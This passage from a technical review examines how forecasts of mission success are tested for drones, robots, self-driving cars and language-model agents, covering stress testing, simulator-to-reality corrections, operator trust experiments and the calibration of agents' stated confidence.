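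Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed only if the tester knows which conditions cause crashes. If a drone can also crash in light winds because of a sensor error, a test made up mostly of strong gusts will rarely include that case, and the estimated crash probability will probably be too low. The weights also depend on the simulator's probabilities for extreme gusts, and there are usually few real measurements of these.

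Adaptive stress testing, one of the methods in the survey by Corso and colleagues, looks for the dangerous conditions automatically. It trains a second program to choose disturbances, such as gusts and sensor errors, at every step of a simulated flight. This program receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for improbable disturbances, so it searches for the most likely way to make the drone crash. Engineers can examine the resulting sequence of events. If the crash needs only a moderate gust and a small sensor error, they can test whether better sensing would prevent it.

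Such a search looks for failures instead of sampling flights as they would naturally occur, so it doesn't estimate how often the drone fails. If it finds nothing, failures may be rare or the search may have been poor.

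## Mission-level tests on drones and robots

A mission forecast is useful if the missions it rates poorly fail more often than the ones it rates well. Checking this requires a forecast made before each mission and a result recorded afterwards. The main studies of drones and cars each provide only part of that evidence, mostly from simulated vehicles.

### A surveillance aircraft in calm and windy air

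*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applied generalized outcome assessment, the score based on ranked classes of results, to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan. The aircraft had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as possible, while saving battery and staying off the ground.

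The controller relies on a learned world model. To train the model, Conlon and colleagues recorded 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The model is a recurrent network that predicts the aircraft's state up to ten seconds ahead. Like PETS, the planner uses the model to replan at every step, here once a second. The reward is 10 points per target, with a penalty of only 0.01 for being on the ground, so total reward would have been a poor measure of mission success.

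To assess the aircraft, they simulated 25 missions without wind and 25 in a constant wind of 7 metres per second. The starting direction and speed varied. They ranked the results by battery level, by time to the first target and by number of targets, and computed the score for every possible minimum standard.

| | No wind | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at the end, mean (standard deviation) | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
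| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |
| Rating for "at least 40% battery" | Very good | Very bad |
| Rating for "first target within 20 s" | Very good | Very good |
| Rating for "at least 3 targets" | Very good | Even chance |
| Rating for "at least 4 targets" | Very bad | Very bad |

The score depended on the spread of results as well as the average. Missions in wind reached only half a target fewer on average, but individual results ranged from zero to four targets. The rating for reaching at least three targets therefore dropped from very good to an even chance.

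The verbal ratings are stronger than the results justify. The paper defines "very good" as high certainty of success but applies it to every score above 0.5. If the final battery levels followed a bell curve, about 70% of the windless missions would end with at least 40% charge, a score of 0.59, and about 29% would in wind, a score of −0.59. A supervisor who heard "very bad" would not expect success nearly three times in ten. The sample is also small, so even if all 25 windless missions reached three targets, the failure rate could still be up to 11% under the failure-counting rule.

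If both winds are equally likely, the wind accounts for 23% of the variance in battery level, by the law of total variance. The rest comes from the starting conditions and the planner's random search, whose effects the experiment does not separate.

On a laptop, simulating the 25 missions took 46.7 seconds on average, and computing the scores took half a millisecond. That is fast enough for an assessment before take-off, but a new one in flight would take up most of the 60-second mission, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and wait for it as a ground robot can. Conlon and colleagues suggest reusing earlier rollouts, but a change in the weather could make them invalid.

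The study does not test whether the score predicts mission failure, because the same 25 missions supplied both the score and the evidence for it. The paper is also unclear about where these missions ran. One diagram shows rollouts from the learned world model, but according to the description of the experiment, they ran in Gazebo. If they did run in Gazebo, the assessment used the same simulator as the missions themselves and contained no error from the world model.

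### Erratic steering and unsafe flights

Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, compared signs of uncertainty in each flight with that flight's outcome. They simulated drones running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with its camera-based obstacle-avoidance program, which is conventional software and not a trained policy. The drones had to fly a set route past box-shaped obstacles. A search program moved and resized the boxes to make the route harder, and the researchers ran each layout nine or ten times because the same layout could produce different flights.

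The researchers use "decision uncertainty" to mean steering commands that are inconsistent or contradict each other within a short time. Three of them looked at plots of the flights and voted on whether each flight was uncertain and whether it was unsafe. A flight was unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path that looked likely to end in a collision.

| | First test set | Second test set |
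|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 13% | 25% |
| Unsafe flights that showed uncertainty | 64% | 89% |
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 50% | 74% |
| Other flights that were unsafe | 6% | 4% |

Erratic steering was a strong warning sign, but the drone steered steadily in 36% of the unsafe flights in the first set and 11% in the second. The true link between uncertainty and safety may also be weaker than these figures suggest, because the same people judged both from the same plots.

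Khatiri and colleagues also built an automatic alarm, Superialist. It uses an autoencoder trained to rebuild five-second stretches of the drone's heading during normal flight. The autoencoder rebuilds unusual swings badly, and the alarm goes off when the error stays high. It caught 84% of the flights that people had labeled uncertain in the first set and 93% in the second, and at least 90% of its alarms were correct.

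It was worse at predicting danger. In the first set it caught 13 of 25 unsafe flights, and 17 of its 30 alarms were false. In the second it caught 120 of 138, and 42 of its 162 alarms were false. The first alarm came an average of 50 seconds (first set) or 42 seconds (second set) before the drone got within 1 metre of an obstacle. That gives a pilot time to take over, but because the alarms come during the flight, they don't help a dispatcher decide whether to launch.

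These obstacle courses were deliberately difficult. The alarm went off on about 10% of safe flights in both sets. If 1% of ordinary flights were unsafe and the alarm performed as it did on the second set, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. The study did not include easier flights, which would probably cause fewer false alarms.

### What the planner does with an uncertainty estimate

Vehicle software is often a chain of modules, in which one module forecasts what other road users will do and the next plans a path. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that a module's uncertainty estimate has meaning only through what the later modules do with it. They express this with the law of total probability:

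P(cost too high) = Σ P(cost too high | ℓ, z) × P(ℓ | z) × P(z)

Here z is the type of traffic scene, and ℓ describes the forecasting module's predicted uncertainty and its actual error. The first factor depends on the planner and the second on the forecasting module.

Suppose a planner's cost is too high in 1% of cases when the forecast is right, 4% when it is wrong but flagged as uncertain, and 30% when it is wrong and unflagged. If 90% of forecasts are right, 8% are wrong and flagged, and 2% are wrong and unflagged, the cost is too high in 1.8% of all cases. A more careful planner might reduce the 30% to 10%. The module could then leave three times as many wrong forecasts unflagged (6% of all forecasts instead of 2%), and the overall rate would still be only 1.7%. How good the uncertainty estimate has to be therefore depends on the planner.

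Deglurkar and colleagues tested this on recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. The software only produced plans and never moved a car, so no mission could fail. They used two measures of uncertainty about the nearest road user: the spread within its most likely manoeuvre, and the uncertainty about which manoeuvre it would choose. One planner responded to uncertainty by keeping further away, and another by giving priority to staying in its lane. The costs in the table are multiplied by 100 and measured relative to a system that knew the road user's true path. Lower costs are better.

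| Uncertainty measure | Planner's response | Overall driving cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Spread within the manoeuvre | Keep away | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Choice of manoeuvre | Keep away | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Spread within the manoeuvre | Keep to the lane | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Choice of manoeuvre | Keep to the lane | −0.19 | 8.28 |

Using uncertainty about the choice of manoeuvre gave the best safety cost with one planner and the worst with the other, so examining the forecasting module alone could not have shown which of the two measures was better.

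Using an uncertainty estimate badly can also be worse than not using one. In recordings from a Boeing aircraft approaching to land, a detector looked for vehicles on or near the runway and gave each detection a confidence score. A tracker that ignored these scores had a miss rate of 21.7%, while a simple tracker that used each score by itself had a miss rate of 28.6%. A tracker that used the recent history of scores had a slightly lower miss rate than the one that ignored them, at 20.4%, but a higher false-positive rate, at 7.9% compared with 4.8%.

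### Lowering trust in a predictor while driving

Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, let a simulated car adjust its trust in a forecasting module as it drove. The module, a neural network, predicts six possible paths for each nearby vehicle. The fallback is a simple rule that other vehicles will keep their present speed and steering. The planner combines the two:

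traffic cost = ω × cost under the network's forecast + (1 − ω) × cost under the fallback

The weight ω depends on how far the network's recent forecasts were from what the other vehicles did:

new ω = 0.25 × old ω + 0.75 × 2/(1 + eᵈ)

Here d is an average forecast error that gives more weight to paths to which the network assigned higher probabilities. If d is zero, ω moves towards 1. If d rises to 2 when ω is 1, the next value of ω is 0.43, and the fallback has more influence than the network.

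The car had to overtake, cross a junction and drive through a town. The simulation continued after a crash, so one run could include several crashes.

| | Network only | Adjustable trust |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 144 | 720 |
| Mean crashes per run | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Runs without a crash | 36% | 51% |
| Progress along the route | 72.6% | 73.0% |

The reduction in crashes is far larger than chance would explain, and the car did not achieve it by driving shorter distances. But Ullrich and colleagues did not test the fallback alone or a fixed mixture of the two forecasts, so the benefit may come from mixing in a simple forecast, whatever the value of ω. This would fit their finding that judging the network on the last 30 steps instead of only the last one made no significant difference. They also do not report whether ω fell before crashes, so the study does not show that ω predicts them.

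### The gap between simulator and reality

Suppose the drone succeeds on 92% of missions in the simulator and 82% in reality. A thousand simulated rollouts would estimate the success rate with a standard error of 0.9 points, and a million would reduce that to 0.03 points, but the estimate would still be 10 points too high. Every rollout contains the same wrong assumption about friction, drag or lighting, so the spread of their results doesn't reflect it. This is epistemic environment uncertainty, and only real-world observations can reduce it.

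Learned world models can overestimate or underestimate how often a policy succeeds. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the videos that such models generate with results from a conventional simulator. Earlier models often showed a robot completing a task after a grasp that had actually failed. According to the fitted line, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time. The errors were therefore largest for the policies that most needed to be rejected. *Physical AI* describes a model called Ctrl-World that underestimates success because it gets contact and motion wrong.

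Some recent models come much closer. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates differed from those of real robots by 2.4 percentage points on average, with a language model judging success in the generated videos. Many studies report only a correlation. *Physical AI*, for example, cites a correlation of 0.78 between real success and success in the model WorldGym. Correlation helps in ranking policies, but it can't establish that a policy meets a standard, because a simulator that always overstates success by 20 percentage points would still have a perfect correlation.

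The gap between simulation and reality can also be large for one system and small for another. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a physical four-legged robot, controlled by a policy trained with reinforcement learning, on 200 speed and direction commands and repeated each two-second test in simulation. The correlation between the real and simulated tracking errors was only 0.07, so the simulator was almost useless for predicting which commands the robot would follow badly. For a real self-driving system, the correlation was above 0.9. The simulator in that case had reconstructed the scenes the car had driven through, which probably helped.

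### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Real trials are expensive. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number in studies of robot manipulation at 10 to 60. Badithela and colleagues, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of them to measure and correct the simulator's error. They run the policy in reality and in simulation under matching conditions, and add many more simulated runs:

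estimate = average of the simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

For the drone, suppose 92% of 1,000 simulated missions succeed. The engineers also run 50 other missions both in simulation and on the real drone, and 46 succeed in simulation but 41 in reality. The real success rate on those 50 missions is 10 percentage points lower, so the engineers subtract 10 points from the 92% and estimate a real success rate of 82%.

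The precision of this estimate depends on whether the same missions fail in simulation and in reality. Suppose 40 missions succeed in both, six only in simulation, one only in reality, and three in neither. The standard error is then 5.2 points, slightly better than the 5.4 points from the 50 real flights alone. If the simulated results did not help predict which real missions would fail, the standard error would be 6.7 points, and the engineers would do better to use the real flights alone. The method helps only if the real-minus-simulated differences vary less than the real results do.

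Badithela and colleagues tested the method, SureSim, on a physical robot arm that picked up and placed objects using policies learned from demonstrations. The arm received partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp, so the intervals are for an average score from 0 to 1. For the first policy, they tried each of about 120 objects from five positions, and simulated each attempt 20 times with small changes in position to reduce noise. They computed the intervals from random samples of 60 of these objects.

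| Policy | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

With the first policy, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. More simulation helps only up to a limit, because the error in the correction depends on the number of real trials. The real and the extra simulated objects should also come from the same population. But here the real ones were mostly toy kitchen items, and the extra ones came from a library of 3D models that the researchers had filtered for similarity.

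Luo and colleagues reduce the risk of a poor simulator by giving its results a weight that depends on the correlation, ρ. With n pairs and k extra simulated runs, the best weight gives

variance of the estimate = (variance of real results / n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

With plenty of simulation, a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results removes 81% of the variance in the estimate, while a correlation of 0.5 removes 25%. For the real car at junctions, 138 pairs of real and simulated runs, plus 781 extra simulated runs, estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as 807 real runs would have alone. For the four-legged robot, the variance of the estimate fell by only 0.3%.

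They then used some of the robot's pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This reduced the variance by about 6%, as much as about 13 more real runs would. The paper reports a gain equivalent to 38% more runs, but that figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training. Most of the improvement may come from the command, since the simulated error alone predicted so little.

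Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages and doesn't address rare, severe outcomes. Their usual confidence intervals are also approximate with small samples. Badithela and colleagues found that the method's coverage could get worse as they added simulated runs, whereas SureSim's guarantee holds for any number of runs.

### Using simulators only to choose bets

Both methods need matching pairs, and an outdoor gust is hard to match. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid pairs by letting only real trials count as evidence. For each possible success rate μ, a program starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that μ is the true rate. After each real trial,

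new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − μ))

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and λ is the stake, fixed before the trial. If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The program therefore rules out every μ for which it does reach 20. The range of values that remain is a 95% confidence interval.

The simulators only help to choose λ. Suppose the program is betting against a success rate of 50%, and the simulators predict 90%. The recommended λ is 1.6, so each success multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and each failure by 0.2. Six successes in a row bring the wealth to 34, which rules out 50%. If the simulators predict only 60%, λ is 0.4 and ruling out 50% takes 17 successes in a row. A bad simulator makes the interval wider, but the interval is still valid. The program gives more weight to simulators whose predictions have matched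 the real results so far.

Engineers may stop testing at any time, unlike in the failure-counting tests, where adding flights after a failure breaks the guarantee. On artificial data and real robot results, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

As with failure counts, the interval applies only to the mix of conditions in the real trials. If those trials were all run on calm days, adding simulated storms does not make the result valid in strong wind.

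## Experiments with human operators

An accurate forecast improves a mission only if it leads someone to make a better decision. To test whether it does, researchers give people similar missions with and without the forecast and compare what they do. Most of these experiments have used simulated robots and participants recruited online.

### Trust, reliance and performance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, such as launching a drone or leaving a robot to steer itself. Reliance is appropriate when people use the machine for jobs it can do and not for jobs it can't. Mission performance is how well the mission turns out.

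Increasing an operator's trust in a controller doesn't always improve the operator's decisions. In the earlier example, policy A keeps enough battery reserve on 99.4% of short flights but only 16% of long ones. A dispatcher who trusts it completely will launch both short and long flights. A report that convinces the dispatcher not to launch the long ones may lower their trust in the policy but improve their decisions.

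People who trust a machine equally may also behave differently towards it. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a thesis, fitted a mathematical model to data from 340 participants and found that their decisions to rely on a machine depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. An experienced pilot might therefore take over from a drone sooner than a novice who trusts it just as much.

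Some experiments measure only perceptions. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) studied pedestrians at a crossing without signals, where an autonomous car showed how confident it was in its decision to give way. An explicit confidence level on an external display conveyed the uncertainty better than changes in the car's movement, and pedestrians preferred it. They also viewed the car more positively when the displayed confidence was higher. A display that always showed high confidence might please them just as much, even if the car were unreliable. Pedestrians also face different choices from a supervisor deciding whether to take control.

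### Driving a robot past craters

For *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long. They could drive it themselves, let it drive itself, switch between the two at any time, or abort the mission. The map showed only the obstacles near the robot and the areas it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the mission in failure. Debris knocked the robot onto a neighbouring square, but only when it was driving itself, so people had an advantage around debris.

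In half the missions, the screen showed a report such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Each report used one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The outcome score from 100 simulated runs determined the label in informed reports, while random reports used a label chosen by chance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of report, and to a robot that either followed its planned policy or chose a random action half the time. They did not tell participants which kind of report or robot they had.

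| | Reliable robot, compared with erratic | Informed report, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Fewer | Fewer |
| Size of effect on mission results (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Trust in the robot's reliability | Higher by 1.0 standard deviation | No significant difference |
| Trust in the robot's capability | Higher by 1.13 standard deviations | No significant difference |

The paper gives the effect of informed reports as 0.22 and calls it moderate, but its test statistic and sample of 904 missions give 0.15, which is usually considered small. The very low p-value also somewhat overstates the evidence, because the test treats missions as independent although each participant completed about eight.

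Trust depended mainly on how well the robot drove. The abstract mentions small increases in trust from the reports, but neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that participants may have rated only the robot's driving and ignored the quality of its reports.

### Fewer failures, more aborted missions

Participants aborted more missions when they had a report. A drop in failures is therefore not enough to show that they made better decisions. If every report read "very bad", participants could abort every mission, and none would fail.

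Whether an abort is a good decision depends on its penalty. Participants started each mission with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort, and 0.1 for every step they drove themselves. If the robot drove all the way, aborting gave a higher expected score only when the chance of failure was above 60%. Driving 30 steps by hand lost as many points as aborting.

Suppose the dispatcher has 50 short flights and 50 long ones for policy A, with the same penalties as before for failing and cancelling. Launching everything gives about 58 successes and 42 failures, and loses about 212 points. Cancelling the long flights gives about 50 successes and almost no failures, and loses about 152 points, so it is better despite producing fewer successes. If the penalty for cancelling a flight were 4.5 points instead of 3, launching everything would be better.

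The study did not test informed reports against random ones for their effect on failures, so some of the reduction could come from the caution that any report might cause rather than from the information in it. The informed reports may also have been too optimistic for the erratic robot. According to the paper, the 100 simulated runs used the planned policy, while the erratic robot departed from that policy on about three steps in eight. If so, those reports left out a large source of planner uncertainty.

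### Following the report, right or wrong

To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues compared the number of steps taken by the robot and by the participant:

control share = (robot's steps − participant's steps) / (robot's steps + participant's steps)

The result is 1 if the robot drove all the way and −1 if the participant did. Participants drove significantly more when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". This held for informed reports alone and for all reports together, including random ones. People tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate, so a badly calibrated report could make their decisions worse. They still let the robot drive for part of some missions with poor ratings, and the researchers suggest investigating whether people are biased towards automation.

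Control share doesn't measure whether each handover was wise. If a participant drives five steps through debris and the robot drives the other 30, the share is 0.71. That may be the best way to divide the work, even though the share suggests heavy reliance on the robot. The report was also a single label for the whole mission, so it didn't show where to take over.

*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) also describes an online navigation study, which found better task performance, better-informed choices of who should drive, and increased trust. The two papers have such similar designs that they may share participants, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

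### Updating the report during a mission

A report made before the robot starts goes out of date if a new obstacle appears. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) built the surprise index, the check for unlikely observations described earlier, into a program that monitors a robot's position.

Once a second, the program computes the index for each of the three position coordinates and takes the lowest. If that value is below a threshold, the program simulates the rest of the mission ten times, starting from the robot's current position and including any obstacles it has detected. It then updates the rating on the supervisor's screen.

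The check takes about 3 milliseconds, but in the simulations each full reassessment took 46 seconds on average. The threshold controls how often the program assesses the mission, from only once, before the start, at zero to almost continuously at 1. Across seven thresholds, higher ones gave ratings closer to those from constant reassessment but used more computing time. The researchers preferred a threshold close to zero for their robot and suggested a higher one for a Mars rover, where early warning matters more than delay.

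Using the lowest of three indices increases false alarms. If the model is right and the coordinates vary independently, at least one index falls below 0.05 on 14% of checks, compared with 5% for a single coordinate. In the threshold tests, the researchers set a minimum spread for the predicted positions, which should reduce these alarms. The new rating is also imprecise because it uses only ten simulated runs, so a supervisor could see it change when nothing about the mission has changed. If the robot has an 80% chance of finishing in time, there is an 11% chance that it will do so in all ten runs and a 12% chance that it will do so in six or fewer.

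The trigger also worked on a real wheeled robot. In 20 drives per condition, the index was significantly lower when the robot met sandbags or a cardboard box missing from its model than when the model included the sandbags.

But detecting a surprise is easier than explaining it. The program could add the box to the model only because the box carried a printed marker that the robot's camera could recognise. Without the marker, the stopped robot would still have triggered a reassessment, but the simulated runs would have shown a clear path, and the supervisor could have received a high rating for a stuck robot.

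### What the updates changed

The clearest performance gain was the extra deliveries in the simulated experiment by Conlon and colleagues, which involved no people. In a second test, the researchers added obstacles at step 10 and removed them at step 30, or did the reverse. The ratings fell when the mission became harder and rose when it became easier. A supervisor needs both kinds of update to decide when to take control and when to hand it back.

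The test with a human supervisor was only a demonstration. The 2024 paper's first author supervised the real robot in ten runs. When a box blocked its path, the rating dropped to "very bad", and he drove the robot around the box. After he returned control, the rating rose to "very good" and the robot finished the mission by itself.

There were no comparison runs without updated reports. The supervisor also had a video feed and live position data, which could have shown that the robot had stopped. Israelsen and colleagues list this work among human-participant studies with findings similar to earlier ones, but the 2024 paper describes it as a proof of concept and recommends full studies with people.

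*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, a short project notice, describes a larger test in which 21 people had other tasks to do while working with a real ground robot that updated its forecasts. The notice gives no results. Such a study could show whether updates help people decide when to look at the robot, which can't be tested if participants watch one robot continuously.

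### Do separate scores help?

Israelsen and colleagues summarise the study that comes closest to testing a breakdown of uncertainty by source. In it, 255 people, also recruited through Mechanical Turk, decided whether to approve or cancel simulated deliveries by the doughnut truck. Participants saw the outcome score in words, the solver-quality score in words, both, or neither. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a little for cancelling and a lot if the gang caught the truck.

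The group with both scores completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, which supports reporting the two scores together. Its trust was only slightly higher. Israelsen and colleagues consider the small increase reasonable because the deliveries were difficult and the truck often failed. A large increase would have suggested that the reports were simply making people more trusting.

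The experiment separated only part of the uncertainty, because the outcome score mixes all three sources. No group saw a separate score for the quality of the truck's model or for how well its goals matched the user's. Participants could only approve or cancel. They could not give a poor planner more computing time, clarify an order or have the wind measured, so the study could not test whether knowing the source of the uncertainty helps people choose the right remedy.

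No experiment described here gave people separate estimates for planner, task and environment. A direct test would tell every group the same overall chance of success but give only some groups a breakdown by source. Suppose each mission has a 60% chance of success, and only one of three possible repairs would help, raising it to 90%. People who guess which repair to make would average 70%, and people with a perfect breakdown would reach 90%. The breakdown could therefore add at most 20 percentage points, and less if it were sometimes wrong or people misunderstood it. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* proposes separate measures for the robot's self-assessment, its communication and the person's understanding, which would help locate such errors.

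### From recruited participants to trained operators

Because the online studies randomly assigned participants, they are good evidence that a report can change the behaviour of people who know little else about a robot. They are weaker evidence of how much a report would change a trained operator's decisions.

An operator can learn from experience how accurate the reports are, but each participant in the grid-world study saw only about four reports. If half the missions succeed and each report is either favourable or unfavourable at random, the reports will match the results on at least three of four missions 31% of the time. Participants therefore had little chance to discover that their reports were random. An operator with hundreds of missions might learn to ignore bad reports, but might also stop checking reports after a long run of accurate ones.

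Experience with one system could also mislead an operator using another. In the grid world, "very good" meant a score of at least 0.75, but in the simulated aircraft missions it meant a score above 0.5. Reporting the estimated probability of success beside the label would reduce this problem.

Real stakes also change how much risk an operator should accept before aborting. The bonus scheme made aborting worthwhile only when the chance of failure exceeded 60%. If losing a drone costs 50 times as much as cancelling its flight, the dispatcher should cancel whenever the chance of loss exceeds 2%. A report that separates easy missions from nearly hopeless ones would help the online participants, but this dispatcher needs one that can distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

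## Measurements on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by sending messages and using software tools. Unlike a trained flight policy, it can estimate its chance of success in words at any point in a run. Software tasks are also easy to repeat, so researchers can compare thousands of these forecasts with what happened, which was mostly not possible in the studies of drones and cars.

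### The parts of a run

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a flight to Boston on Friday. The request is the task. The agent's messages and tool calls, such as a search of the airline's database, are its actions. The search results and the customer's replies are the observations. The task, actions and observations together form a trajectory. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* adds a state with two parts: the record of the conversation, which the agent sees in full, and the database, which it sees only through its tools. The database is a hidden variable, like wind that the drone can't measure.

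In the paper's formula, which uses the entropy chain rule, the request term corresponds to task uncertainty, the action terms to planner uncertainty and the observation terms to environment uncertainty. The match is not exact because an observation can also change the task, as when the customer replies that next Friday would do too.

The paper tested three measures of action uncertainty on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The twelve scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 across two language models and two kinds of business.

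### Why step confidence does not multiply

If each step of a 100-step run succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, all 100 steps succeed in 37% of runs. Without independence, the same step rate is compatible with very different rates of error-free runs. Suppose an agent misreads 1% of requests and then gets every step wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Its step rate is 99%, and 99% of its runs are error-free. If the agent instead makes exactly one error in every run, at a random step, its step rate is still 99%, but none of its runs are error-free.

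Lin and colleagues define trajectory reliability, R, as the probability that the whole run achieves its goal. If no error can be repaired, the correct product is

R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_T)

where λₜ is the chance that step t fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. The usual shortcut replaces this with the step's overall failure rate, which also counts failures that follow earlier ones.

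They measured the difference on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk. An agent using Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs of up to 50 steps. A step counted as an error if it lengthened the plan that an expert program would need to finish the job. Multiplying the step rates gave a predicted 49.0% of runs free of errors after 20 steps, but the actual share was 62.2%. After 50 steps, the predicted share was 13.9% and the actual share was 27.4%.

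The strength of the link between steps depended on what counted as a correct step. Under the lenient rule, which accepts any step that doesn't lengthen the plan, the correlation between a step's success and an error-free record before it was only 0.035. It was 0.395 when a step had to bring the goal closer. Because the lenient rule accepts steps that achieve nothing, a run can fail without a single error, and the published counts imply that about 70 runs did.

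If an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps repaired half its errors without using extra steps, and the steps were independent, 61% of 100-step runs would succeed instead of 37%. In ALFWorld, repairs were common but rarely enough for the run to succeed. After the first error, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length in 60% of the affected runs, yet only 10% of them succeeded. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 63% and 8%. Lin and colleagues blame the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder tasks probably also cause both more errors and more failures, so errors may not explain all of the gap in success between runs with and without errors.

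Multiplying an agent's *stated* confidences also compounds any overconfidence in them. If an agent answers four questions with 95% confidence each but is right 80% of the time, the product is 81%, while the true chance of four right answers is 41% if they are independent. In a test with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found a correlation between errors in only one of four conditions. In that condition, overconfidence at single steps shifted the product by 47 percentage points, while the correlation shifted it by only 5.

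### Overconfidence late in a run

Lin and colleagues tested forecasts of the whole run by having agents state at every step how likely they were to succeed in the end. They call a forecast calibrated only if it matches the success rate at each step number separately. They also report the direction of the error, because forecasts that are too low early and too high late can cancel out.

The table shows the average forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points. The questions require an agent to look up several articles.

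| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same questions | 71.7% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 51.4% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 31.7% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in their runs, although the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 forecasts. Part of the reason is that easy tasks finish sooner. The easiest type of household task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Most runs that reach step 45 therefore fail. An agent that gave the same forecast throughout would be about right at the start and far too optimistic by the end.

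The two household agents were also *under*confident about their individual steps, and more so towards the end. Checking one kind of forecast therefore tells you little about the other.

Several choices in the evaluation changed the conclusions:

- **Pooling the steps.** On the questions, a single correction fitted to all of Qwen's forecasts cut the pooled calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.
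- **Comparing with a clock.** A simple model that knew only the step number reached an AUROC of 0.755 on Qwen's household runs, compared with 0.533 for the agent's own forecasts. For Llama the scores were 0.768 and 0.293, so its successful runs tended to have *lower* forecasts than its failures. With Gemini, the agent's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did.
- **Using the final length.** On the questions, adding the run's total length raised the AUROC of the simple model from 0.562 to 0.645. That comparison is unfair, because nobody knows the total length while a run is in progress.
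- **Looking only at calibration.** Correcting Llama's forecasts brought the calibration error almost to zero by giving nearly every run the same forecast, which is useless for telling good runs from bad ones.

### Forecasts and results in programming

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files of a real software project. For each task, one agent wrote the code, and a second agent using the same model estimated the chance that the code would work. The second agent could read files but not run tests. The table gives average forecasts at three points during the work and after it.

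| Model | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell during the work and rose again once the reviewer saw finished code. The fall did little to distinguish successes from failures, because forecasts for both dropped by almost the same amount. It also doesn't contradict the late overconfidence in the other study, because this study includes every run at every checkpoint, while the other study's late steps include only the long runs.

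Forecasts made before any code existed distinguished successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished code did (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.51 to 0.58). With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer.

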